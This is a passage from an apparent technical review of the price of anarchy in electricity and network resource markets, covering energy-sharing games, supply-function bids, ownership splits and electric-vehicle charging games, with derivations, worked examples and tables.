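The paper works through a case with two households that must cut 100 and 200 kilowatts, with a price impact of half a cent per kilowatt. If they don't trade, the total cost is 456 dollars. At the optimum, the first household cuts about 217 kilowatts and the second about 83, for 333.50 dollars. At the equilibrium they cut 175 and 125, for 349.13 dollars, so strategic bidding stops about a third of the useful trade and the price of anarchy is 1.047. The three-step proof, with trades in place of total quantities, gives a bound of 1.20. (These totals require linear cost terms of 0.42 and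 0.72 dollars per kilowatt, which is ten times what the paper prints.)

The main efficiency theorem is that the average cost gap between equilibrium and optimum tends to zero as N grows, provided that the cost coefficients and the required reductions stay within fixed limits. The paper also has a bound on the ratio, PoA ≤ 1 + K/N for some positive constant K, which it calls β, but no written proof of it. The penalty supplies one. If no household's optimal trade exceeds T units, and the optimal cost averages at least k > 0 dollars per household, then

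$$\text{PoA} - 1 \le \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sum_n \bar{t}_n^{\,2}}{\sum_n C_n(\bar{x}_n)} \le \frac{T^2}{2\alpha k(N-1)} \le \frac{T^2}{\alpha k}\cdot\frac{1}{N}$$

The condition on k excludes cases that the paper's assumptions allow. Required reductions can be close to zero, which can make the optimal cost close to zero too. The ratio can then be large even though the gap is small.

The published proof for the average gap compares the formulas for $x_n^*$ and $\bar{x}_n$ and concludes that they differ by at most a constant over N. One line of it turns a fraction upside down, but the conclusion is correct. Subtracting the condition for the optimum from the condition for the equilibrium gives

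$$a_n(x_n^* - \bar{x}_n) = (\lambda^* - \bar{\lambda}) - \gamma t_n^*$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the equilibrium price and $\bar{\lambda}$ is the marginal cost at the optimum. The differences $x_n^* - \bar{x}_n$ add up to zero, which makes $\lambda^* - \bar{\lambda}$ a weighted average of the $\gamma t_n^*$. If no equilibrium trade exceeds T units either, no household's marginal cost can therefore move by more than 2γT. Its quantity moves by at most 2γT divided by the smallest slope, which shrinks like 1/N. The total loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n a_n(x_n^* - \bar{x}_n)^2$, so the loss per household shrinks like 1/N², faster than the paper's bound suggests.

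Another theorem in the paper is that, for a fixed N, total cost at the equilibrium falls as the price sensitivity α rises. The proof compares the equilibria for two values of γ. Each minimises cost plus a penalty on trade, and the penalty is heavier for the larger γ. If the allocation under the heavier penalty had a lower true cost, it would have to involve more trade, because otherwise it would also have a lower total of cost and penalty than the other allocation under the lighter penalty. But a heavier penalty can't increase trade, so it can't lower the true cost.

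The paper also covers the case where the resources stay the same and the number of owners changes. A single owner of everything minimises the cost, so the price of anarchy is one. With two or more owners there is a loss. If all resources have the same quadratic coefficient and every owner has the same number of them, there is always a way to split each owner into several without raising the total cost. The successors of each owner must be all sellers or all buyers. Each successor trades less than the original owner did, and the price impact is smaller because more participants respond to the price. So the loss is zero with one owner, appears with two, and under these conditions can shrink again as ownership spreads.

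Line limits complicate the sharing game more than they do the utility's market. In *Buy or Sell?*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2019) let prices differ between locations and have the platform choose the prices that vary the least among those that keep every line within its limit. They prove that if a line limit binds, the game has either no equilibrium or infinitely many. They fix this with a rule that caps the gap between a household's price and its marginal cost, in the household's favour, at $\gamma|t_n|$, the markup it would obtain without congestion. With this rule the equilibrium is unique and minimises the cost plus the same penalty on trades, and the average cost gap again tends to zero.

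In the two-household example, the households would trade 2.83 units at the optimum and 2.43 at the equilibrium if the line between them were large enough. If the line carries only 2 units, they trade 2 at both the optimum and the equilibrium, so strategic behaviour causes no loss.

### Capacity limits and flexible consumption

Chen, Zhao and colleagues let each household choose how much to produce and consume, within upper and lower limits on each. The household sells its production minus its consumption, $t_n$. The production cost and consumption benefit don't have to be quadratic, as long as marginal cost rises and marginal benefit falls at rates between two positive limits that don't depend on N.

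The equilibrium again minimises the total net cost plus $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sum_n t_n^2$, under the same capacity limits as the optimum. Production and consumption at the equilibrium are unique, but several sets of bids, with different prices, may lead to them. The choice of bids changes how much money passes between households but not the total net cost.

The proof of the bound follows the same steps with the signs reversed, because the net costs are negative. Write $J^*$ for the total net cost at the equilibrium and $\bar{J}$ for the total at the optimum. The capacity limits mean that no household can trade more than some amount T, so $J^* - \bar{J}$ is at most $NT^2/(\alpha(N-1))$. (The penalty argument gives half of this.) Each household on its own has a net cost of at most −k, where k is positive, and the optimum does at least as well in total, so the size of $\bar{J}$ is at least kN.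 Dividing gives

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{J^*}{\bar{J}} \ge 1 - \frac{C}{N-1}, \qquad C = \frac{T^2}{\alpha k}$$

Their example with three households shows how much the constant C matters. The largest trade that the limits allow is 25 kilowatt-hours, α is 100, and the household that gains least from its own electricity has a net benefit of 1.44 dollars. This makes C about 4.3, and the bound at N = 3 is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The equilibrium reaches 99.6% of the best possible benefit. If further households stayed within the same ranges, the formula would not guarantee 95% until there were 88 households in total.

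The 1/N² argument also applies here. Changing both production and consumption doubles the constant, so the loss is at most $4\gamma^2\sum_n\bar{t}_n^{\,2}/m$, where m is now the slowest rate at which any marginal cost rises or marginal benefit falls. The argument still holds with capacity limits because it requires only that the set of feasible allocations be convex.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also prove that each household's own production and consumption approach their optimal values. This does not follow from the price of anarchy tending to one, because a single household could stay far from its optimal choice as the market grew, and its waste would become negligible relative to the total.

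At the equilibrium, each household produces and consumes exactly as a price-taker would at the price $\lambda - \gamma t_n$, which differs from the market price by at most γT. The market price is itself within γT of an optimal price, meaning a price at which price-takers would choose the optimum. Each household therefore acts on a price within 2γT of an optimal one. If a price change of one dollar moves any quantity by at most L units, then each household's production and consumption are within 2LγT of their optimal values, a bound that shrinks like 1/(N − 1).

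### A bound that does not depend on costs

All these bounds contain the participants' costs. Johari and Tsitsiklis have a bound that contains only N. In their market, participant n's bid is

$$x_n = x_{\text{tot}} - \frac{w_n}{\lambda}$$

and it chooses the number $w_n \ge 0$. Rearranged, $w_n = \lambda(x_{\text{tot}} - x_n)$, so the bid fixes the amount of money that goes to everyone else. For any convex costs and any N above 2, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(N − 2). That is 1.5 for four participants, 1.125 for ten and about 1.01 for a hundred.

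With two participants this market breaks down. Whatever participant 1 sells, its revenue equals $w_2$, so it wants to sell as little as possible, and so does participant 2. With more than two, working out the effect of one bid on the price gives the condition

$$C_n'(x_n)\left(1 + \frac{x_n}{(N-2)\,x_{\text{tot}}}\right) = \lambda$$

The markup is now a percentage of the participant's own marginal cost. A participant with a fifth of the market adds 20% when N is 3 and 2.5% when N is 10.

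Xiao, Bandi and Wei (2023), in *Supply Function Equilibrium in Networked Electricity Markets*, prove the bound for generators on a power grid. They find the modified cost whose slope is the left-hand side of the condition:

$$\hat{C}_n(x) = \left(1 + \frac{x}{(N-2)x_{\text{tot}}}\right)C_n(x) - \frac{1}{(N-2)x_{\text{tot}}}\int_0^{x} C_n(s)\,ds$$

The equilibrium minimises the sum of these modified costs. Each is at least as large as the true cost, because the two are equal at zero and the modified cost rises at least as fast. Each is also at most $1 + x/((N-2)x_{\text{tot}})$ times the true cost, because the integral is not negative. Therefore

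$$\sum_n C_n(x_n^*) \le \sum_n \hat{C}_n(x_n^*) \le \sum_n \hat{C}_n(\bar{x}_n) \le \left(1 + \frac{\max_n \bar{x}_n}{(N-2)\,x_{\text{tot}}}\right)\sum_n C_n(\bar{x}_n)$$

No participant provides more than the whole requirement, so the expression in brackets is at most 1 + 1/(N − 2). The costs cancel because the penalty is a fraction of the cost.

Some markets come very close to this limit. Suppose that four participants must provide 100 units. Participant 1 can make the first 99 for free and any further unit for 1 dollar, while the other three can make any amount at 1.49 dollars a unit. The total cost is lowest, at 1 dollar, if participant 1 makes all 100 units. But when it is already selling 99 units, it would mark up the next one by 49.5%, to 1.495 dollars, so the others make the last unit for 1.49 dollars. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.49, against a limit of 1.5. The waste is only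 49 cents on 100 units, so here too the ratio is high because the lowest possible cost is small.

If no participant has a large share at the optimum, the bracket in the proof is much closer to one than 1 + 1/(N − 2). In the market with two types, the largest optimal quantity is 4/3 out of N units, and the bound becomes 1 + 4/(3N(N − 2)), or 1.017 for ten participants. The exact price of anarchy for ten is 1.000015, compared with 1.0006 under the bids with α = 1. The slope of the bids, which the operator does not set here, is $(x_{\text{tot}} - x_n)/\lambda$ at the equilibrium. This is between 6 and 7, so the other participants replace a withheld unit after a much smaller rise in price than with α = 1.

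Xiao and colleagues apply the same refinement to transmission lines. A generator can't sell more than its local customers use plus what its lines can carry away, so low line capacity limits its share and lowers the bound. On a standard test network with 1,888 nodes, their bound falls from 1.052 with no congested lines to 1.009 with 90% of the lines congested. The actual price of anarchy rises slightly over the same range, from 1.0075 to 1.0089, so congestion tightens the bound without making the market more efficient.

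The two kinds of bid differ most when one participant has far lower costs than the rest. Suppose ten participants provide 10 units in total, and nine of them have the cost x²/2 while the tenth has a marginal cost of a tenth of a cent. With α = 1, the tenth participant's markup is γ times its quantity, however low its cost, so it provides only about 5.3 units and the price of anarchy is about 125. With the bids of Johari and Tsitsiklis, the markup is a percentage of its very small marginal cost, so it provides nearly all 10 units and the price of anarchy is barely above one.

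A third kind of bid has no such protection at any N. Suppose that participants bid the slope itself, $x_n = \beta_n\lambda$. The price then rises by $\lambda/(x_{\text{tot}} - x_n)$ when participant n withholds a unit, and the condition for its best quantity is

$$C_n'(x_n) = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{x_n}{x_{\text{tot}} - x_n}\right)$$

Marginal cost is positive, so $x_n$ must be less than half of the requirement. Even if one participant could provide everything at almost no cost, the others would still have to provide more than half, however high their costs. The price of anarchy therefore has no upper limit for any number of participants from three up.

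## Which kinds of growth lower the price of anarchy?

In the utility's market, the equilibrium minimises the true costs plus the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sum_n x_n^2$, where $\gamma = 1/(\alpha(N-1))$. A newcomer raises $N$, which lowers $\gamma$ if nothing else changes, but usually something else does. The utility may need more flexibility than before or the same amount, the operator may reset $\alpha$, and the newcomer may bring its own generator or take over part of someone else's.

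### When the requirement grows, and when it doesn't

In the market with two types of participant, half have the cost ½x² and half have the cost x². For any price impact γ, the ratio there is

$$\text{PoA} = 1 + \frac{\gamma^2}{2(3+2\gamma)^2}$$

Under replication, each newcomer adds as much to the requirement as each existing participant does, and α stays fixed. The price of anarchy then approaches one at the rate 1/N², as calculated earlier.

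Now suppose the utility needs the same total however many participants there are, so each newcomer shrinks everyone's share. The formula does not include this total, because if everyone provides half as much, the waste and the optimal cost both fall to a quarter and their ratio stays the same. With these costs, the price of anarchy therefore falls exactly as fast as it does under replication.

The two kinds of growth differ once costs have a linear part. Suppose that every unit costs everyone an extra dollar. The extra dollars add to the total cost but not to the waste, and with a fixed requirement they add up to the same sum at any N. The quadratic part fades, because many small contributions cost less than a few large ones. If y is the average quantity per participant, the ratio becomes

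$$\text{PoA} = 1 + \frac{y}{y+\tfrac{3}{2}}\cdot\frac{\gamma^2}{2(3+2\gamma)^2}$$

Under replication, y stays constant and only γ lowers the ratio. With a fixed requirement, y falls as 1/N, so the first fraction also goes to zero. This second effect is not evidence of stronger competition, because participants may be as strategic as before but now manipulate a part of the cost that hardly matters.

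### A price sensitivity that shrinks as the market grows

In their simulations, Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues let the utility choose

$$\alpha = \frac{2\delta}{\kappa(N-1)}$$

where κ, as before, is the steepest slope of any marginal cost and δ is a number between 0 and 1. The price impact is then γ = κ/(2δ), and N has dropped out. In the two-type market without the extra dollar, κ is 2, so δ = 0.6 gives γ = 5/3 and a price of anarchy of about 1.035, whether there are two participants or a million. Raising δ toward 1 brings the ratio down to 1.02 but no further. As δ approaches zero, the ratio rises toward 1.125, which is the cost of splitting the requirement equally.

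The table gives the excess cost over the optimum in the two-type market with the extra dollar. The requirement is 2 units when N is 2 and either grows in proportion to N or stays at 2. In the last two columns, δ is 0.6.

| Participants (N) | Growing requirement, α = 1 | Fixed requirement, α = 1 | Growing requirement, shrinking α | Fixed requirement, shrinking α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
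| 10 | 0.02% | 0.007% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.0002% | 0.000007% | 1.4% | 0.05% |

Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues correctly note that their upper bound gets close to one when α(N − 1) is large, but their rule keeps α(N − 1) at 2δ/κ. The bound still falls in their simulations because they fix the requirement at 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and most of the cost is linear.

A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows the size of the effect. The simulations draw the slope $a_n$ from between 0.003 and 0.005 dollars per kWh² and the linear term $b_n$ from between 0.35 and 0.45 dollars per kWh, with κ = 0.005. If $a_n$ and $b_n$ are at the middle of their ranges, each participant provides 100/N kWh, and δ = 0.6, the penalty at the optimum is about 20.8/N dollars and the true cost is 40 + 20/N dollars. The bound is about 1.05 for ten participants and 1.01 for fifty. If the utility needed 10 kWh per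 participant instead of 100 in total, the bound would be about 1.05 at every N.

Assuming equal shares makes the price of anarchy seem to fall faster than it does. If the linear terms range evenly from 0.35 to 0.45 and nobody reaches a capacity limit, the optimum takes much more from the cheapest participants than from the rest. The bound is then about 1.08 for ten participants and 1.04 for fifty. The price of anarchy itself is about 1.006 for ten and 1.005 for fifty, so it is close to one at both sizes but hardly falls.

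### Why one bidding algorithm needs a small α and another a large one

Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues want a small α because of how their market finds its equilibrium. Consumers keep their costs private. In each round, every consumer adjusts its bid slightly to lower its own net cost, the grid operator corrects any bids that would overload the network, and the utility announces a new price.

Let $f_n$ be the slope of consumer n's net cost with respect to its own bid. The proof that the rounds converge requires the game to be strongly monotone. This means that for any two sets of bids, with differences $\Delta\beta_n$ between them,

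$$\sum_n \Delta\beta_n\,\Delta f_n \;\ge\; \eta\sum_n (\Delta\beta_n)^2$$

for some positive η. Small steps against the slope then bring the two sets of bids closer together. Part of $f_n$ comes from the payment and part from the cost of providing flexibility. The payment part always helps convergence, and its strength is proportional to 1/α. The cost part can work against it when some participants' marginal costs rise faster than others'. The authors estimate the two parts separately and find that the payment part is strong enough if α is below 2/(κ(N − 1)).

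That condition is sufficient, but it is stricter than it has to be, and a fixed α would also do. Write each change in a bid as $\Delta\beta_n = s + w_n$, where s is the same for everyone and the $w_n$ add up to zero. Only the $w_n$ change anybody's quantity. With quadratic costs, the left-hand side of the inequality works out as

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\left(\frac{N s^2}{\alpha} + s\sum_n a_n w_n + \sum_n a_n w_n^2\right) + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_n w_n^2$$

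Only the second term in the brackets can be negative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(\sum_n a_n w_n)^2$ is at most $N\kappa\sum_n a_n w_n^2$, so the other two terms outweigh it whenever α is below 4/κ, whatever N is. In the two-type market, any fixed α below 2 satisfies this condition, including the α = 1 under which the price of anarchy falls toward one. The shrinking α comes from the method of estimation, and convergence does not require it.

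The households that trade electricity with one another in the model of Chen, Zhao and colleagues use another algorithm. In each round, every household works out its best production and consumption at the latest price, allowing for its own effect on that price. The platform then raises the price by the total shortage divided by αN, or lowers it if there is a surplus. A small α makes these price changes large, so the price can overshoot, bring forth too much supply, and overshoot again in the other direction. The authors prove convergence if

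$$\alpha \ge \frac{2N-4}{(N-1)\,m}$$

where m is the slowest rate at which any marginal cost rises or any marginal benefit falls. This minimum approaches 2/m as N grows. The condition is also only sufficient, and in their simulations the algorithm converged for some smaller values. An α that meets it keeps the price impact at or below m/(2N − 4), so a growing market of this kind does approach the optimum. The choice of α that gives one proof of convergence thus keeps the loss from shrinking, and the choice that gives the other makes it shrink.

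### More owners for the same assets

A market can also gain participants when existing owners break up. No capacity enters the market, and the requirement stays the same.

An owner of several generators shifts production among them until their marginal costs are equal. It needs no market for this and wastes nothing. Only trade between owners suffers from strategic bidding. Suppose that there are R assets, that the marginal cost of each rises by a with every unit, and that N owners have R/N assets each. An owner spreads an extra unit over all its assets, so its marginal cost rises by only aN/R. At the equilibrium, owners carry out the following fraction of the trade that would be efficient:

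$$\frac{aN/R}{aN/R + \gamma} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{R}{\alpha a N(N-1)}}$$

They lose a share of the potential gain from trade equal to the square of the missing fraction. With 12 assets and α = a = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Owners (N) | Assets per owner | Efficient trade carried out | Gain from trade lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 14% | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 2 | 71% | 8% |
| 12 | 1 | 92% | 0.7% |

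The table applies when the division leaves the gain from trade between owners unchanged, for example when one owner starts with all the cheap assets and the other with all the expensive ones. A division can also create a need for trade. Suppose two identical owners must each provide 10 units, and each has one asset with a marginal cost of x and another with a marginal cost of x + 4. Each owner produces 7 units with the first asset and 3 with the second, at a marginal cost of 7 dollars. They have no reason to trade, so the total cost is at its minimum of 82 dollars. If each owner is then divided into two, with one asset and an obligation of 5 units apiece, and α is 1, the cheap producers should sell 2 units each to the expensive ones but sell only 1.5. The total cost rises to 82.50 dollars, although the number of participants has doubled.

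The theorem on ownership in *An Energy Sharing Game with Generalized Demand Bidding* excludes such cases. It requires equal quadratic coefficients, equal numbers of assets, and that an owner's successors be all sellers or all buyers. Whoever divides the owner can choose how much of its obligation each successor inherits. In the example, obligations of 7 and 3 units would meet the condition, and nobody would need to trade. The theorem gives no guarantee for a break-up that ignores who will need to trade with whom, and according to the paper, the total cost need not change steadily with the number of owners in general.

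They also tried ten randomly drawn sets of assets with different quadratic coefficients. The cost was lowest with a single owner. With two or more owners, it fell as the number of owners rose. The pattern also held when owners had different numbers of assets. In the runs with equal numbers, however, the assets were divided according to the theorem's condition, so those runs provide little evidence about divisions that ignore it.

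### One large buyer among many small ones

One participant can also stay large while the others become small, as firm 1 did in the Cournot market with straight-line demand. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study the same problem among buyers. N users share a communication link with a capacity of one unit. User n pays its bid of $w_n$ dollars and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. The price of the whole link, λ, is therefore the total of the bids. User n values a share d at $U_n(d)$ dollars, and the marginal value of capacity never rises as the share grows.

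A price-taker would buy until its marginal value equals λ. A strategic user knows that the others bid fixed sums. If it already has a share d and takes slightly more, the others' money chases less capacity, and the price rises at the rate λ/(1 − d). The user pays this increase on everything it buys, so it stops where

$$U_n'(d_n)(1-d_n) = \lambda$$

This condition doesn't depend on the number of users. A user with half the link holds back as much against a thousand rivals as against one, because its price impact depends on the total capacity its rivals hold, not on how many there are.

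As in the utility's market, the equilibrium solves a slightly wrong optimisation problem. It maximises the total of the modified values

$$\hat U_n(d) = (1-d)\,U_n(d) + \int_0^d U_n(z)\,dz$$

whose slopes are the left-hand sides of the condition. If $U_n(0)$ is not negative, each modified value lies between half the true value and the true value. The same chain of inequalities that bounds the price of anarchy in the utility's market then shows that the equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total.

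Johari and Tsitsiklis improve this to three quarters. The equilibrium depends only on the slope of each $U_n$ at the equilibrium share, so replacing every $U_n$ with a straight line of that slope leaves the shares unchanged. They prove that the replacement can only lower the efficiency, which means that the worst case has straight lines. Measure values so that the user with the highest value gets 1 dollar for the whole link. The optimum gives that user everything, for a total of 1. At the equilibrium, the user has a share s, and in the worst case the other N − 1 users split the rest equally and all have the same lower value v. The equilibrium condition is

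$$1-s = v\left(1-\frac{1-s}{N-1}\right)$$

and the total value is s + v(1 − s). Substituting for v leaves a function of s alone:

$$s + \frac{(1-s)^2}{1-\dfrac{1-s}{N-1}}$$

For a given s, this function falls as N rises. Minimising it over s gives

$$\text{worst efficiency} = 1 - v^2, \qquad v = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

| Users (N) | Value of the link to each small user (v) | Share of the large user (s) | Worst efficiency |
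|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 71% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 63% | 79.8% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 54% | 76.3% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 75.1% |
| limit | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |

The guarantee therefore weakens with every user who joins. Its limit of 75% corresponds to a price of anarchy of 4/3 if the ratio is defined as the optimum divided by the equilibrium value.

The table shows the worst case at each N, but a single market can also become less efficient as small users join. If all the small users have v = 0.5, efficiency is 83.3% with two users in total and 76.3% with ten, and it approaches 75%. The large user's share of the link falls from two thirds with one small user to about half with many, and the rest goes to users who value it half as much. Each small user holds so little of the link that it bids almost up to its full value, while the large user still bids well below its own.

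Adding large users, by contrast, lowers the loss. Suppose that k large users each value the whole link at 1 dollar, and that very many small users each value it at v. Each large user takes a share of 1 − v, provided that these shares total no more than the whole link, and the small users take the rest. Efficiency is lowest when v is 1 − 1/(2k), where it equals 1 − 1/(4k). That is 87.5% with two large users and 97.5% with ten. If the small users keep the value 0.5 from before, a second large user removes the loss entirely, because the two large users take half the link each. The loss in this market depends on the number of users who value the capacity most, and that number can stay at one while the total number of users grows without limit.

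The three-quarters guarantee also holds when users bid separately for each of several links in a network, but it requires fixed capacity. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018) let the link carry more traffic at a rising marginal cost and subtract that cost from the users' total value. The loss can then reach about 34%. At least for the family of power functions they examine, the loss returns to 25% as the cost curve approaches a hard limit on capacity.

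### Losses that have nothing to do with the price

More participants reduce the loss from market power when they make each participant's influence on the price less important. Some losses have another cause. The game of 0s and 1s in the article by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in which efficiency falls from a third toward a quarter, has these payoffs for each participant:

| Own bid | All others bid 0 | Somebody else bids 1 |
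|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

A participant who raises their bid from 0 to 1 gives up one unit. If nobody else bids 1, the switch also gives three units to each of the other N − 1 participants, for a total of 27 units with ten participants and 297 with a hundred. The benefit to others grows with N, but the bidder receives none of it, so nobody bids 1.

This game has no prices, so it has no price impact for new participants to reduce. Chen, Zhao and colleagues cite it to warn against assuming that stronger competition makes a market more efficient, and to explain why they prove convergence in their own market.

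### A more efficient market with more demand spikes

Growth that lowers the price of anarchy can still make a market worse in a way that the ratio doesn't measure. *Efficiency-Risk Tradeoffs in Dynamic Oligopoly Markets* (Huang, 2013) studies electricity consumers who arrive at random over a series of periods. Some must use their power at once, while others, such as the owners of electric cars, can split their consumption between the period in which they arrive and the next. Generating a total of U units in a period costs U²/2, and the price per unit is U.

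Flexible load arrives in any period with probability q. To vary market power, Huang keeps the size of this load the same and divides it among N consumers who arrive together. They can see how much other load has to be served in the current period. For each unit of it, they postpone a total of

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\frac{N}{N+1}q}}$$

units of their own. If q is 0.9, this is 0.29 for a single consumer, 0.41 for two, 0.64 for ten and 0.76 in the limit. A single consumer postpones little because moving its own load pushes up the price it will pay in the next period. As N rises, each consumer has less influence on either price, and in the limit the group's behaviour minimises the average cost of generation.

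Postponing load in busy periods evens out demand most of the time, which lowers the average cost. But a consumer can postpone its load only once. Each group that arrives postpones its own load to the next period to make room for the load already waiting, and the next group does the same. If the backlog has grown large and no flexible consumers arrive, all of the waiting load has to run at the same time. In Huang's simulations, extreme spikes in demand occurred mostly in such periods.

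Huang measures robustness as the probability that total demand stays below a high threshold. As the number of consumers N rises, the market becomes more efficient but less robust. Huang, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2014) find the same trade-off in *Efficiency-Risk Tradeoffs in Electricity Markets with Dynamic Demand Response*, where consumers who act alone waste money on average but cause fewer demand spikes than consumers who cooperate.

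The model assumes that every consumer has full information about the waiting load, which Huang acknowledges is a strong assumption when there are many consumers. It also allows consumers to sell power back, but simulations without that option gave similar results. The cost U²/2 already penalizes spikes heavily, and the larger market still has the lower average cost. The extra spikes therefore make the larger market worse only if they do harm beyond the cost of generating the power, such as by making the supply less reliable.

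## Is a market of price-takers efficient in the first place?

In the utility's market, price-takers reach the social optimum, so the price of anarchy falls toward one if price-makers' behavior approaches price-taking as participants are added. In other markets, the outcome is inefficient even when everyone is a price-taker, and it can stay inefficient however many participants join.

The price of anarchy is the product of two factors:

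$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\text{cost at the Nash equilibrium}}{\text{cost at the price-taking equilibrium}} \times \frac{\text{cost at the price-taking equilibrium}}{\text{cost at the social optimum}}$$

The first factor tends to one if the Nash equilibrium approaches the price-taking equilibrium as N grows. The second has nothing to do with price impact, and in many markets it is the same at every N. If the first factor tends to one, the price of anarchy tends to whatever the second factor is, so it tends to one only if price-takers are efficient. (The first factor can also be below one, because price-makers sometimes do less damage than price-takers.)

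### Charging a fleet of electric vehicles

Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros (2018), in *On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games*, study N owners of electric vehicles who decide how much to charge in each hour of the night. Let $z_t$ be the average demand per vehicle in hour t, including the demand of users who can't shift their consumption. The price in that hour is $f(z_t)$. It depends on the average because the model lets generating capacity grow with the fleet. Owner n charges $x_{n,t}$ in hour t and pays $\sum_t f(z_t)x_{n,t}$. The social cost is everybody's electricity bill, divided by N:

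$$J = \sum_t f(z_t)\,z_t$$

The cost of one more unit in hour t depends on who is counting.

| Who decides | Cost of one more unit in hour t |
|---|---|
| A price-taker | $f(z_t)$ |
| A price-maker | $f(z_t) + x_{n,t}f'(z_t)/N$ |
| A planner who minimises the total bill | $f(z_t) + z_t f'(z_t)$ |

The price-maker's extra term shrinks as 1/N, so in a large fleet owners behave almost like price-takers. The planner's extra term is the amount by which one more unit raises the bill for all the other units in that hour. This term does not contain N, and no owner has a reason to consider it, however large the fleet.

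### Prices that make the two conditions proportional

The extra term does no harm if the price is a pure power of demand, $f(z) = az^k$ with a and k positive. Then $zf'(z) = kf(z)$, and the planner's cost of one more unit is

$$f(z) + zf'(z) = (k+1)f(z)$$

Every hour costs the planner k + 1 times as much as it costs a price-taker. Each vehicle has to get its charge at some point, so only the relative costs of different hours matter, and these stay the same when every cost is multiplied by the same number. The price-taking equilibrium is therefore optimal, even if vehicles have different needs, deadlines or limits on charging speed.

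With a linear price, the planner counts everything exactly twice. The result then also covers prices that depend on demand in other hours, provided that demand in hour 1 affects the price in hour 2 as strongly as demand in hour 2 affects the price in hour 1. Earlier theorems required identical vehicles or prices that depend only on the current hour, or held only in a probabilistic sense.

Suppose there are two hours, the price equals demand per vehicle, and each of N vehicles needs 2 units. Other users consume 1 unit per vehicle in the evening and nothing at night. Price-taking vehicles charge 0.5 units in the evening and 1.5 at night, which makes demand 1.5 in both hours. The total bill is then 4.50 dollars per vehicle, the lowest possible. A price-making vehicle charges more at night than in the evening, so it gains more from lowering the night price. It therefore moves a further 1/(2(N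 + 1)) units into the evening, and the price of anarchy is $1 + 1/(9(N+1)^2)$.

### Where the square root comes from

For linear and pure-power prices, Paccagnan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{PoA} \le 1 + \frac{c}{\hat J\sqrt N}, \qquad c = R\,L_J\sqrt{\frac{2L}{m}}$$

Here $\hat J$ is a positive number that the optimal bill per vehicle always exceeds, and R is the greatest length of any vehicle's charging plan, treated as a vector. L and m are the fastest and slowest rates at which prices respond to demand, and $L_J$ is the fastest rate at which the bill J responds to demand.

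The proof measures how far the Nash equilibrium is from the price-taking one. Let $z^*$ and $p^*$ be demand and prices at the Nash equilibrium, and $\hat z$ and $\hat p$ those at the price-taking equilibrium. At the price-taking equilibrium, nobody can find a cheaper plan at the current prices, so

$$\sum_t \hat p_t\,(z_t^* - \hat z_t) \ge 0$$

At the Nash equilibrium the corresponding statement is only approximately true, because owners also consider their own effect on the price. That effect is at most LR/N, and no plan is further than 2R from another, so

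$$\sum_t p_t^*\,(\hat z_t - z_t^*) \ge -\frac{2R^2L}{N}$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$m\sum_t (z_t^* - \hat z_t)^2 \;\le\; \sum_t (p_t^* - \hat p_t)(z_t^* - \hat z_t) \;\le\; \frac{2R^2L}{N}$$

The argument bounds the squared distance by a constant divided by N, so the distance is at most a constant divided by √N. Multiplying this by $L_J$ gives a bound in dollars.

The last step gives a looser bound than necessary when the price-taking equilibrium is optimal. The bill J is convex, so the loss is at most the sum of the planner's marginal costs at $z^*$ multiplied by the differences $z_t^* - \hat z_t$. Those marginal costs are k + 1 times the prices, and the second inequality already limits that sum. The loss per vehicle is therefore at most $2(k+1)R^2L/N$. This bound, which is not in the paper, has no square root. In the two-hour example, R = 2, L = m = 1 and c = 12, and the three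 values compare as follows.

| Owners (N) | Exact price of anarchy | Bound with 1/N | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0009 | 1.36 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 1.00001 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 1.000000001 | 1.0004 | 1.03 |

As in the utility's market, the published bound is very loose.

### Any other shape can fail

The planner's costs are proportional to the price-takers' at every level of demand only if $zf'(z)/f(z)$ equals a constant k for all z. Only pure powers have this property. Paccagnan and colleagues construct, for every other price function that meets their technical conditions, a sequence of games whose price of anarchy tends to a number above one.

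For example, suppose that the price is f(z) = 1 + z, that each vehicle needs 3.5 units in its battery, and that a cold battery loses half of the energy in hour 1 but none in hour 2. A price-taker must buy two units in hour 1 to store one, so it compares twice the hour 1 price with the hour 2 price. In equilibrium each vehicle takes 1 unit in hour 1 at 2 dollars and 3 units in hour 2 at 4 dollars, so a stored unit costs 4 dollars in either hour. The planner uses the marginal cost, 1 + 2z, which is 3 dollars in hour 1 and 7 dollars in hour 2. At the margin, a stored unit therefore costs the planner 6 dollars in hour 1 and 7 dollars in hour 2. The planner would shift some charging to hour 1, taking 1.2 units then and 2.9 in hour 2, and each vehicle's bill would fall from 14 to 13.95 dollars.

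The limit is above one, as the theorem implies, but only by 0.4%. A price with the wrong shape does not always cause a loss. If the battery stored energy equally well in both hours, price-takers and the planner would both equalise demand between the hours, for any increasing price function that applies in every hour. An earlier theorem shows that identical vehicles with one-for-one trade-offs of this kind reach the optimum in a large fleet. Paccagnan and colleagues recommend pure-power prices to system operators because they work for every set of charging constraints.

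### The ceiling of 4/3

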